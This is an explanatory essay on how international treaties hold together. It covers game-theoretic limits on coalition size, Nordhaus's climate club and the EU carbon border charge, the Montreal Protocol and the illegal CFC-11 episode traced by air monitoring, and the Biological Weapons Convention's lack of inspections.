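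Some problems have a natural threshold. Suppose restraint is worth nothing to anyone unless all ten states restrain, as when the aim is to keep a dangerous invention from existing. A state that refuses then really does lose its 6.5, because the other nine can't secure the benefit without it. Free-riding disappears, and each state should restrain if it trusts the rest to do so. The agreement can still fail if being the only state with the invention is worth more than 6.5, because a state would then do better by refusing, whatever the treaty's terms.

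### Punishment over time

States deal with each other year after year, which gives them another way to punish cheating. Suppose the ten agree that if anyone stops restraining, everyone stops for good. A cheat gets 9 instead of 6.5 in the year it cheats and nothing afterwards. Cheating therefore leaves a government worse off if it gives next year more than 28% of the weight it gives this year. In Harstad's version, where states choose how much to restrain, the weight has to be at least one half, and again this minimum doesn't depend on how many states take part.

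Whether an agreement holds also depends on how likely cheating is to be detected. If governments value next year half as much as this one, the ten-state agreement holds only if the others would notice cheating nearly 40% of the time. Detection also matters in Harstad's model, and he concludes that better monitoring allows deeper cuts.

This is much more encouraging than a limit of three or four, but Barrett doubts that states would carry out the punishment. Once one state has cheated, the other nine would each give up 5.5 a year to punish it. They would do better to overlook the offence or negotiate a new deal, and the cheat knows this. Barrett therefore allows only punishments that the punishers, as a group, would want to impose.

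Suppose a state that cheats must restrain alone for a year as punishment. In a group of five, each of the other four gains 1 by punishing the cheat but 1.5 by forgiving it and returning to full restraint at once. They would therefore forgive, so the threat of punishment is not credible. In a group of four, each of the other three gains 1 by punishing and 0.5 by forgiving, so they punish. The limit on group size is again four states, no matter how patient they are.

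Barrett also argues that a treaty that can deter states from leaving can deter them from cheating, because a cheat can do the others no more harm than it would as a non-member. Compliance is therefore not the real obstacle. McEvoy and Stranlund reply that this works only if states can see one another's conduct. In their model the members pay for an inspectorate. If inspection costs each member 1 in the ten-state example, a member's total cost rises to 4.5 and the stable group grows from four to five, because it now takes five members to make restraint worthwhile. The total gain rises slightly, from 26 to 27.5. But if restraint already costs 9.5, adding inspection makes the treaty a loss even with all ten states inside, so they won't sign one.

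### Larger treaties by other means

The limits of three and four come from models in which a state thinking of leaving expects the other members to stay and keep acting in their own interest. Harstad reviews models in which the state also considers whether others would leave after it. In the ten-state example, this makes a treaty of eight stable too. If one state left, the remaining seven would each gain 3.5, less than the 4 they could have as outsiders to a group of four. More would leave until only four remained, and the first leaver would end up with 4 instead of the 4.5 it had as a member. In the version where restraint comes in degrees, the stable sizes are 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20. These models assume that a state can't rejoin after leaving, which is harsher than most real treaties.

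A treaty's length can also keep members in. Harstad and Marco Battaglini modelled countries that invest in clean technology between negotiations. A country that has already invested can cut emissions more easily, so the others press it to accept a tighter limit at the next round. Countries foresee this and invest too little, which economists call the hold-up problem. A long treaty avoids it. But if one country stays out, the members may prefer a short treaty so that they can bring it in next time. Everyone then invests less in the meantime, which also hurts the country that stayed out. This makes staying out less attractive, and the stable treaty can have many more than three members.

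This result is fragile because it depends on the members preferring to wait for the missing state, and in a large treaty one more member may not be worth the wait. Harstad also reports that when Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) changed the timing to remove the hold-up problem, large treaties no longer formed.

Long commitments also have a drawback, because nobody knows what limits will be right in several decades. The best commitment is shorter when the future is more uncertain. Harstad suggests that commitments should stay in force while states negotiate replacements, instead of expiring. If the talks fail, a state that has not prepared then faces the old, strict limit, which gives it a reason to invest.

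Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, assume that members cooperate only partly, and find that a coalition can start small and grow large. They also find that narrow treaties that require a lot tend to last, while broad ones that require little tend to be short-lived.

### Making outsiders pay

So far outsiders have lost nothing except the treaty itself. Suppose instead that the treaty binds its members to restrain however few they are, and that each member imposes a loss of 0.5 on each outsider, at no cost to itself. Let k be the number of states that have already joined. For the next state:

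payoff from joining = (k + 1) − 3.5 = k − 2.5

payoff from staying out = k − 0.5k = 0.5k

A state does at least as well by joining as by staying out when k − 2.5 ≥ 0.5k, where k is the number of states already in the treaty. This holds when k is at least 5. With five states in, the next one gets 2.5 either way. With six in, it gets 3.5 by joining and 3 by staying out. The last state gets 6.5 by joining and 4.5 by staying out, so the full treaty is stable.

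In general, k must be at least the net cost of restraining (here 3.5 − 1 = 2.5) divided by the penalty each member imposes. If each member's penalty is 0.3, the tipping point rises from five members to nine. If it is below about 0.28, even nine members are too few, and a state never faces more than nine.

Below the tipping point, members leave until the treaty collapses. A lone first member would lose 2.5, so nobody joining is also a stable outcome. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) similarly conclude in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a global public good produces at best a coordination game. In such a game, each state is better off doing what it expects the others to do, so either everyone or nobody may join, depending on what states expect.

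A threshold is much more useful with penalties than without them. If the treaty takes effect once six states have ratified, no state has to go first. Each of the six gains 2.5 instead of nothing, and one that drops out gets no more than 2.5 even if the other five go ahead. The remaining four then join because joining leaves them better off.

Penalties usually cost something to impose, however. Suppose each one costs the member 0.25. A state that joins takes on the job of penalising the 9 − k states still outside, so the condition becomes:

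k − 2.5 − 0.25(9 − k) ≥ 0.5k

This gives k ≥ 6.33, so the tipping point moves from five members to seven. If imposing each penalty lowers the imposing country's payoff by 1, the tipping point moves to eight. Once every country has joined, there is nobody left to penalise, so penalties no longer reduce any country's payoff.

The arithmetic assumes that members impose the penalties they have promised, but they are tempted not to when the penalties hurt them too. If nine states are members, penalties from five are enough to persuade the tenth to join. The other four could impose no penalties without changing the result, and every member would like to be one of those four. Members are then tempted to free-ride on others' penalties instead of on others' restraint. If the outsider still refuses to join, the members may bear the burden of the penalties year after year without changing its decision.

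A treaty can also reward states for joining. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) agreed to protect the fur seals of the North Pacific, which hunters were wiping out by shooting them at sea. According to Barrett's slides *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, the treaty worked because it banned hunting at sea, redistributed the catch, enforced participation and compliance, and deterred newcomers. The countries that owned the breeding islands gave Japan and Canada a share of the skins taken on land, so both had more to lose by leaving. The parties also closed their markets to skins taken at sea, so hunters sailing under other countries' flags could make little profit. Having only four governments that needed to agree also helped.

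### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus looked for a penalty that countries would want to impose. In his proposed club, each member promises a minimum carbon price at home and puts the same percentage tariff on everything it imports from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join. It can also make the members richer, at least while it is small, because a large buyer that taxes imports pushes down the price its foreign suppliers receive.

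His example is the United States deciding whether to join a club of the other rich countries with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. Without a tariff, it would gain $7.0 billion a year by staying out and lose $1.2 billion by joining, so it stays out. With a 4% tariff, it would lose $8.6 billion by staying out and gain $35.5 billion by joining.

Most of that gain is tariff income and better prices at the expense of countries still outside, so it would shrink as they joined. But even with every other region in the club and a tariff of only 2%, staying out would cost the United States about $10 billion a year, slightly more than the $8.2 billion it would cost to join.

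Nordhaus then ran the model with 15 regions, four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. No region joined at a zero tariff, whatever the carbon price.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | What the tariff has to be |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% secures all the possible gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3% secures all the possible gains |
| $50 | 36% | 5% secures nearly all of them |
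| $100 | 72% | Even 10% does not bring every region in |

*From Nordhaus's simulations, at 2011 prices and emissions.*

When the club requires a carbon price of $100 a tonne, most regions would rather pay the tariff than cut emissions so deeply. Few regions then join, so few charge the tariff and staying out costs little. The ten-state tipping point works the same way. With a middling tariff, the average carbon price worldwide is lower when the club requires $100 than when it requires $50.

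Across all the runs with a tariff, Canada joined in 88% and the European Union in 83%, compared with 70% for the United States, 63% for China, 53% for India and 45% for South Africa. Joining costs the most for economies that burn a lot of carbon per dollar of output.

### Doubts about the club

The model assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus would ensure this by amending international trade law to permit the tariffs and prohibit retaliation. But the states that would have to accept the amendment include the ones it would penalise. If outsiders do retaliate, the tariffs cost members money instead of benefiting them, and the club needs more founding members before it starts to grow. The governments most committed to climate action don't necessarily control the markets that outsiders depend on, so the club may not get the founders it needs.

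Even without retaliation, WTO rules are a problem because they restrict tariffs that discriminate between members. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a club that would comply with these rules. It would begin with a "coalition of the willing" and judge countries by their total emissions, so that governments needn't argue about whether one country's carbon tax equals another's regulations. But according to the paper, the club's success may depend on the United States joining, or at least not taking countermeasures.

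Members would also have to agree on a price. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, points out that any estimate of the harm from carbon depends on a judgement about how much to value the future. Countries already struggle to settle this at home, let alone with each other.

Later models support the basic idea but disagree about how high the club's tariffs would have to be. Bourany (2024) finds that the best club has a carbon tax of $110 a tonne and a tariff of 50%, ten times the tariff Nordhaus needed for a $50 price. Even that club leaves out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, whose economies depend on selling fossil fuels. Its tax is set below the ideal $130 to keep more countries in.

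In the model in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, every country ends up joining the climate club. The club achieves between 33% and 68% of the ideal cut in carbon, depending on whether its founders are the European Union alone, the European Union and the United States, or both of them and China. Weaker founders can still get every country to join, but only by requiring less of members.

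### What the European Union's border charge has shown

No group of countries has yet built the club Nordhaus described. The G7 governments set up the Climate Club in December 2022, and dozens of countries have joined, but it puts no tariffs on non-members. The nearest thing to his penalty is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, a charge on imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers pay for the carbon emitted in making the goods, at a price based on the EU's permit market, minus any carbon price the producer has paid at home.

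This is the kind of carbon duty that Nordhaus thought would do little for participation. It covers only emissions from making traded goods, and most emissions come from elsewhere. A country's coal plants, for example, mainly produce electricity for its own people, so a border charge barely affects them. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* estimates that the best possible carbon border taxes would achieve only 3.4% of what ideal worldwide carbon pricing could. The EU's main aim, in any case, was to stop its own heavy industry from moving abroad.

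Still, the deduction for carbon prices paid abroad gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves. A government that taxes its steelmakers' carbon keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. Brazil passed a law for a national carbon market in December 2024 and Turkey did so in July 2025, and in March 2025 China extended its existing market to steel, cement and aluminium. All three had been planning to price carbon for years, so it is hard to tell how much the European charge influenced them. It probably affected, at most, their timing and choice of industries.

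The charge has also drawn the kind of opposition that Nordhaus's model leaves out. India and China have repeatedly objected to it, and Russia took a complaint to the WTO in 2025. In a joint trade statement with the United States that August, the EU promised to look for more flexibility in applying the charge, after American complaints about its effect on small businesses.

There is almost no evidence yet on how the EU's carbon border charge affects trade or emissions. From October 2023, importers only had to report emissions. The charge applies to goods imported from January 2026, and importers start buying certificates to cover those goods in February 2027. The EU is also phasing the charge in until 2034, as it withdraws free permits from its own producers, so for several years foreign firms will face only part of the price.

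## How did the Montreal Protocol get every country to join, and what happened when CFC-11 was made illegally?

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The treaty penalised trade with non-members, nearly three decades before Nordhaus proposed doing the same for carbon. It also paid developing countries to comply, and only a few companies made the chemicals it covered. Researchers still disagree about which of these three factors mattered most.

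The best known of those chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, solvents and insulating foam. They don't burn or poison anyone, and almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They therefore survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone between about 15 and 30 kilometres above the ground absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Up there, ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules, and each chlorine atom (Cl) attacks ozone (O₃) in a cycle:

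Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone means more skin cancer, more cataracts and damaged crops. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted the ozone loss in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Some CFCs last for over a century, so the ozone layer recovers slowly even after everyone stops making them.

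### The treaty's design

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the treaty on 16 September 1987. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The treaty's first limit was mild, only freezing each member's consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level (FCDO, 1990). Members then had to cut consumption by 20%, and the last step in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) was a cut to half of the 1986 level. Producers could exceed their own limit by up to 15% of their 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries inside the treaty.

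To take effect on 1 January 1989, the treaty needed ratification by at least 11 governments that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. According to the treaty print on Qanoon, a legal database, both conditions were met by that date. The 29 countries and the European Community that had ratified used a little over 80% of the world's CFCs. The United States and the European Community were the two largest users, so the treaty could hardly have taken effect without both.

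The original text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Within three years they also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and then ban imports of those from non-members. A company that moved its CFC plant to a country outside the treaty would therefore have lost its customers in member countries. Later amendments extended the import bans to other chemicals, as the Secretariat's current text shows.

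The Montreal Protocol discouraged exports to non-members through the way it calculates a country's consumption, which is production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, under the 1987 text printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported none and exported 30 to another member would have a consumption of 70. If the 30 tonnes went to a non-member, its consumption would be 100, and it would have to supply less to its own people to stay within its limit. In 1990 members agreed to ban exports to non-members altogether from 1993.

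Article 4 also exempted any non-member that could show, with data, that it was keeping to the limits. The penalty therefore applied to governments that wouldn't limit CFCs, whether or not they had signed.

Developing countries got ten extra years to meet each step, provided that they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person per year. At that limit, China and India, which had about two billion people between them around 1990, could have used nearly 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986. The grace period made it cheap for poor countries to join, but the ozone layer would have kept thinning if they had used their full allowance.

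The members could tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, they must first try to agree unanimously on faster cuts, but a two-thirds majority can adopt them as a last resort. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* confirms that these adjustments bind every member, including any that voted against them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The treaty originally required a 50% cut in CFC use, but in 1990 the members agreed to end use in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. A country that disliked the change could escape it only by leaving the treaty and facing the trade bans.

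### China, India and the Multilateral Fund

China and India didn't sign the protocol in 1987. Both governments argued that rich countries had put nearly all the CFCs into the air, and should therefore pay the extra cost of replacing them in poorer countries and share the new technology. The members agreed at a meeting in London in June 1990 and set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both delegations told the meeting that they would recommend membership at home. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992.

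About 150 countries had joined the Montreal Protocol by the end of 1995. After Timor-Leste ratified it on 16 September 2009, every member of the United Nations was a party.

The Fund pays what negotiators call incremental costs. If a refrigerator factory has to replace its foam-blowing machines in order to stop using CFCs, the Fund pays for the change and not for the rest of the factory. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it, and a decision needs a majority of each group. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes. (The WMO is the World Meteorological Organization.)

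By the early 2020s the Fund had approved roughly $4 billion of projects, or well under $200 million a year over three decades. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Of this, $360 million is new money and the rest is unspent from earlier years.

### What happens to a member that breaks the rules

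The members adopted a procedure for violations, on a trial basis in 1990 and permanently in 1992. A case begins when a government reports that it is about to miss a target, another member complains, or the secretariat notices a gap in the data. A committee of ten members then looks for a settlement and reports to the full meeting. The meeting can offer money and advice, issue a caution, or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the restricted chemicals and to draw on the Fund.

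In practice, members have mostly offered conditional help to countries that fail to comply. In 1995, Russia and several of its neighbours reported that they would miss the 1996 deadline. The other members accepted a later schedule but asked Russia for more data and for limits on its exports. International donors paid to shut Russia's CFC factories, and the last of them closed at the end of 2000.

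The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4A*, added in 1997, applies to any member that can't stop producing a chemical for its own market by the deadline. That country must stop exporting used and recycled stocks of the chemical, except for destruction. Smugglers had been labelling newly made CFCs as recycled, and once one inspector has let a cylinder through, the next has little chance of telling whether it is new or recycled.

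### Which part did the work?

The United States had a reason to act regardless of what other countries did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, nearly all from preventing skin cancer deaths far into the future. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion, roughly 65 times the cost. Estimates that reach so far ahead are unreliable in detail, but even if the benefit were 90% smaller, acting alone would still bring benefits worth more than six times the cost.

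This explains why the American government pushed for a treaty, but not why 190 other countries joined. In Barrett's theory, countries that will restrain themselves anyway are the easiest to free-ride on, so a large American benefit should, if anything, have encouraged others to stay out. Poor countries also had less to gain, because fair-skinned people get most skin cancers and because governments with urgent problems put less weight on harm decades away.

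The large producers gave in because they could replace CFCs with substitutes. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have replacements ready in around five years if regulation made them worth selling. In March 1988, after a panel of scientists linked CFCs to falling ozone levels, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company doesn't necessarily lose money by giving up an old product that anyone can make and selling the same customers a patented new one.

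In 1987 nobody was selling a replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators at commercial scale. Chemical companies had studied substitutes in the 1970s but mostly dropped the work because the new gases cost more than CFCs. The treaty's limits created a market for substitutes, and some users then found that they needed no replacement gas at all. Electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water or to solder them in ways that left nothing to clean. So the treaty seems to have been at least as much a cause of the substitutes as a result of them. The small number of producers still mattered, because decisions by a handful of companies could change the world's supply.

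Barrett gives most credit to the trade bans. The evidence is strongest for countries that depended on exports. South Korea made refrigerators, cars and electronics for Western buyers, and joined in February 1992, before the bans extended to products. Taiwan couldn't join because the United Nations doesn't recognise it, but it restricted CFCs anyway, apparently to protect its exports. Members hardly ever had to use the bans, though, so their effect is hard to measure, because trade figures would look the same whether the threat worked perfectly or went unnoticed.

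For China and India, the payments look more important than the trade bans, because both countries had said what they wanted and joined after they got it, and their refrigerator exports were small at the time. But the trade bans had also taken effect by the time they joined, so the dates alone don't show which motive mattered more. A Chinese official thinking about future exports would have had good reason to care about both.

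Most likely, the health benefits and the prospect of new products persuaded the rich producers, the trade bans persuaded exporters, and the Fund persuaded large countries that could otherwise have built a CFC industry to supply their own people. Members hesitate to impose trade penalties that hurt themselves, but banning CFC imports cost them very little and protected their chemical companies from cheaper foreign competition while those companies switched to new products. At $4 billion over thirty years, the arrangement also cost far less than almost any estimate of the harm avoided. Restricting a technology that was worth more to its users would have needed larger payments and harsher penalties.

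### The return of CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam for refrigerators and buildings. By 2010 the treaty banned its production everywhere. Emissions should then have fallen a little every year rather than stopping at once, because old foam and equipment hold a large stock of the gas (known as the bank) that leaks out over decades.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 emissions had risen instead. Average emissions in 2014 to 2016 were about 13,000 tonnes a year (plus or minus 5,000) higher than in 2002 to 2012, an increase of about a quarter, while governments were reporting production close to zero.

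Nobody had measured the gas at a factory, so scientists estimated releases from the total amount in the atmosphere. With round numbers, suppose the air holds 5,000 gigagrams of CFC-11 and sunlight destroys 2% of it each year, or 100 gigagrams. If the total falls by only 40 gigagrams in a year, someone must have released 60. According to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), the concentration fell by 0.8% a year until 2012, but by only 0.5% a year from 2014 to 2018. In this example, those declines are 40 and 25 gigagrams a year, so annual releases must have risen from 60 to 75 gigagrams.

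The weak point in this method is the 2% figure. If winds carried less CFC-11 up to the height where sunlight destroys it, the total would also fall more slowly, without any new emissions. Montzka and colleagues tested this with a model of the atmosphere and found that the true rise in emissions could be as little as half what they had calculated, but that emissions had still risen. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, as it would if someone in the north were releasing more of the gas, because air takes about a year to cross the equator.

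### Finding the source

Identifying the country that is emitting CFC-11 requires a monitoring station nearby and downwind. There is one at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, across the sea from China, and another on the small Japanese island of Hateruma. When polluted air arrives, the instruments record a spike above the clean background level. Researchers then use weather records and a computer model to trace the air's path backwards and work out which areas it crossed.

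A single spike reveals little about the source, which could lie anywhere along the air's path, but hundreds of spikes narrow down the location. Suppose air that crossed only province A arrives 4 units above the background, and air that crossed only province B arrives 1 unit above it. If the winds diluted both plumes equally, A releases four times as much as B. A real calculation covers a whole map at once, starting from a prior guess about where the emissions are and finding the pattern that best reproduces every spike. Because the result could depend on the choice of model or method, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used several of each.

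They reported in 2019 that emissions from eastern China were about 7 gigagrams a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, give or take 3, and that most of the rise came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chipperfield and colleagues, reviewing this work for the treaty's members, widened the margin to 4. They attribute 60% of the global rise to eastern China, give or take 40 percentage points, so the share could be anywhere from a fifth to all of it. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the most recent complete review of the science, gives the share as "at least half".

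Nobody knows where the rest of the CFC-11 came from. The monitoring stations in Korea and Japan detect emissions from eastern China well but can hardly detect those from the country's west and south, and few other parts of the world have a station downwind.

Old foam couldn't explain the rise. Chipperfield and colleagues judge that the extra CFC-11 from eastern China came from new production, and measurements of other chemicals in the air support this. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and eastern China's emissions of that chemical rose from about 6 gigagrams a year in 2011–2012 to about 10 in 2014–2017, then fell back.

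### Who was making it, and what China did

Two investigations published in mid-2018 identified users of CFC-11 in China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, admitted using it. *New York Times* reporters found it in Xingfu, a town in Shandong that makes refrigerators. According to a later *Times* photograph caption, reprinted in Organikos' *ozone progress* (2023), the town defied the restrictions until the government cracked down.

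Foam makers bought illegal CFC-11 because it made good foam and cost less than the legal alternative, a milder ozone-depleting gas whose price had been rising as China phased it out too. The buyers were often small workshops, and anyone with carbon tetrachloride and fairly simple equipment could supply them. In 1999, the Multilateral Fund had agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. The payments closed the registered plants but couldn't stop people from opening unregistered ones when prices made it profitable.

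China's government inspected more than a thousand foam companies, destroyed the illegal production sites it found, and promised new laboratories and monitoring stations. In March 2020 a court in Zhejiang province convicted a company and its manager of using CFC-11, in what officials called the country's first criminal case of this kind. The government later revised its regulations, raising penalties from March 2024. Its inspectors found only a small fraction of the thousands of tonnes a year that the air measurements implied, so either most producers stopped before anyone reached them or the inspections missed them.

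Still, emissions fell, according to two papers published in *Nature* in February 2021, one by Montzka's team and one led by Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University in South Korea. Global emissions were 18 ± 6 gigagrams lower in 2019 than in 2018, which returned them to their 2008–2012 level. Eastern China's emissions were about 10 ± 3 gigagrams below their 2014–2017 average. The rise had begun around 2013 and went publicly unreported for five years, then reversed in about a year.

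The members never put China through the formal procedure for violations. In November 2018 they asked their scientists for a report. Chinese officials denied that the problem was as large as the studies suggested, but they continued the inspections. Publicity probably did much to make China act. The country had benefited greatly from the treaty in money and reputation, and its government had no interest in protecting a few small chemical makers whose product it had banned.

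### What it cost the ozone layer

Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the unexpected emissions between 2012 and 2019 totaled 120 to 440 gigagrams. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how much the old foam would have leaked anyway. Each 1,000 gigagrams of CFC-11 delays the ozone layer's recovery by about three years, so the emissions delayed it by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally, and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. Early news reports described a delay of a decade, which is roughly what could have happened if the emissions had continued indefinitely.

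More of the illegal CFC-11 may escape, because much of it is still in foam inside walls and refrigerators. The foam made with it in eastern China could hold up to 112 gigagrams.

The same episode gives a rough leakage rate for the treaty. In 2019 its technical panel estimated that producers would have needed to make about 40 to 70 gigagrams of CFC-11 a year to explain the measurements, with most of the gas staying in the foam. Legal factories made 350 to 400 gigagrams a year in the late 1980s, so secret production replaced about 10% to 20% of what the treaty had removed, for around six years. The real rate is lower, because output would have kept growing without a treaty. Damage to ozone depends on the total amount released, so leakage on this scale delayed recovery by about a year.

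### Gaps in the treaty and in the monitoring

The 2022 assessment expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The full new edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026. A single year is a poor measure of progress because the size of the Antarctic ozone hole depends on the weather. The hole was small in 2025 but the largest in a decade in 2026, when unusually strong polar winds shielded the cold air in which ozone breaks down. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes a NASA scientist's estimate that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. Since 2000, ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their natural level, according to WMO's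 *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

A legal exemption may now do more damage than the illegal factories did. The treaty lets companies make unlimited amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals if they use them up as raw material for other products, such as plastics and newer refrigerants. The negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would shrink. Reimann et al. (2026) estimate that about 3.6% escapes and find that the use is growing. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a 163% increase between 2000 and 2024. If losses continue at this rate until the end of the century, ozone in the middle latitudes would recover about seven years later (range 6 to 11), a delay at least five times as long as the worldwide delay from the CFC-11 episode.

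The 2022 assessment concludes that gaps in monitoring and uncertainty about old foam make it impossible to be sure that illegal production of CFC-11 has stopped. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that emissions in 2019 were still 1 to 50 gigagrams above what the old bank should have released. The assessment also lists unexplained emissions of several other CFCs and of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty controls under an amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016. Emissions of HFC-23 are as much as eight times larger than expected.

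The members discussed these issues when they met again in Kigali in November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged governments to share their own HFC-23 measurements voluntarily and asked the scientists for more analysis. They also considered building monitoring stations in parts of the world that have few, mainly in the global South, but couldn't agree on the terms for host countries and adopted no decision. A station's readings can be used as evidence against its host country as well as its neighbours. Talks on better import licensing and on illegal trade also ended without agreement and will continue in 2027.

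## Why has the Biological Weapons Convention lasted without inspections?

Instruments on Korean and Japanese islands detected the illegal CFC-11 because the gas had escaped into the air. A secret germ weapons laboratory releases nothing unless something goes wrong, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, has neither monitoring stations nor inspectors. Membership in the treaty has lasted much better than compliance with it. No member has left since it took effect in March 1975, but for its first seventeen years one of the three governments that keep its official copies ran the largest known biological weapons programme in history.

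Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or toxins (poisons made by living things) to harm people, animals or crops. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war. The 1972 convention also forbids governments from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring them.

Article I of the convention restricts germs and toxins by purpose rather than by a list of forbidden ones. The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), reprints the article. Members may not hold agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that they can't justify by protective or other peaceful purposes. They also may not hold weapons or equipment designed to deliver agents or toxins for hostile use. A vaccine company may keep anthrax bacteria, and an army may grow a little to test its masks, but neither could justify a tonne.

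The purpose test has stayed useful because it covers newly designed viruses as fully as it covers plague. Its drawback is that lawful and unlawful work can look the same. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb, much as one data centre can run both permitted and forbidden AI work.

The convention has 189 members, up from 165 in 2011, according to CBW Events (2022), which reports on its meetings. Of the eight states outside it, Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have never signed, while Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified. Most are poor countries with little capacity to build such weapons. The important holdouts are in the Middle East, where Egypt has long tied its ratification to Israel giving up nuclear weapons.

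### What members have instead of inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit in Geneva, which organises meetings and collects paperwork, has four people (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025), while the Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation in The Hague with several hundred staff.

The convention's main reporting measure is an annual declaration, which members agreed to in 1986. Governments report on their high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons work. In practice, reporting is voluntary, and nobody verifies the declarations. As of September 2025, the most submitted in a single year was 113, from about three in five members. The Soviet Union took part from the first round in 1987 but did not mention its weapons work.

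Members also hold a review conference about every five years, where they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which can investigate. But Russia, Britain, the United States, France and China can each veto a Council investigation.

Russia made the first formal complaint to the UN Security Council in October 2022, when it claimed that the United States was running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The convention's members had already held a consultation on the claim in Geneva. According to the American account in Homeland Security Today's *U.S. Refutes Russia's Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine*, Russian delegates there handed out a statement of the meeting's conclusions before the United States and Ukraine had begun their presentations. In the Council, only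 Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet government signed the convention in April 1972 and ratified it in 1975. Between those dates it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a branch of the drug industry and did make vaccines and antibiotics. Its institutes also worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons, alongside older army laboratories.

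Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and wrote in a memoir that Biopreparat had more than 30,000 staff and the whole Soviet biological weapons program about 60,000. Nobody has been able to check those figures fully, and many of these people worked on ordinary medicines. But one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had enough fermenters to make roughly 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year if the army ordered it.

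The first sign of the Soviet effort was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from an army laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government raised the outbreak publicly during the first review conference, in March 1980, but it couldn't prove anything without access to the city. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible for years. When Meselson got to Sverdlovsk in 1992, his team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

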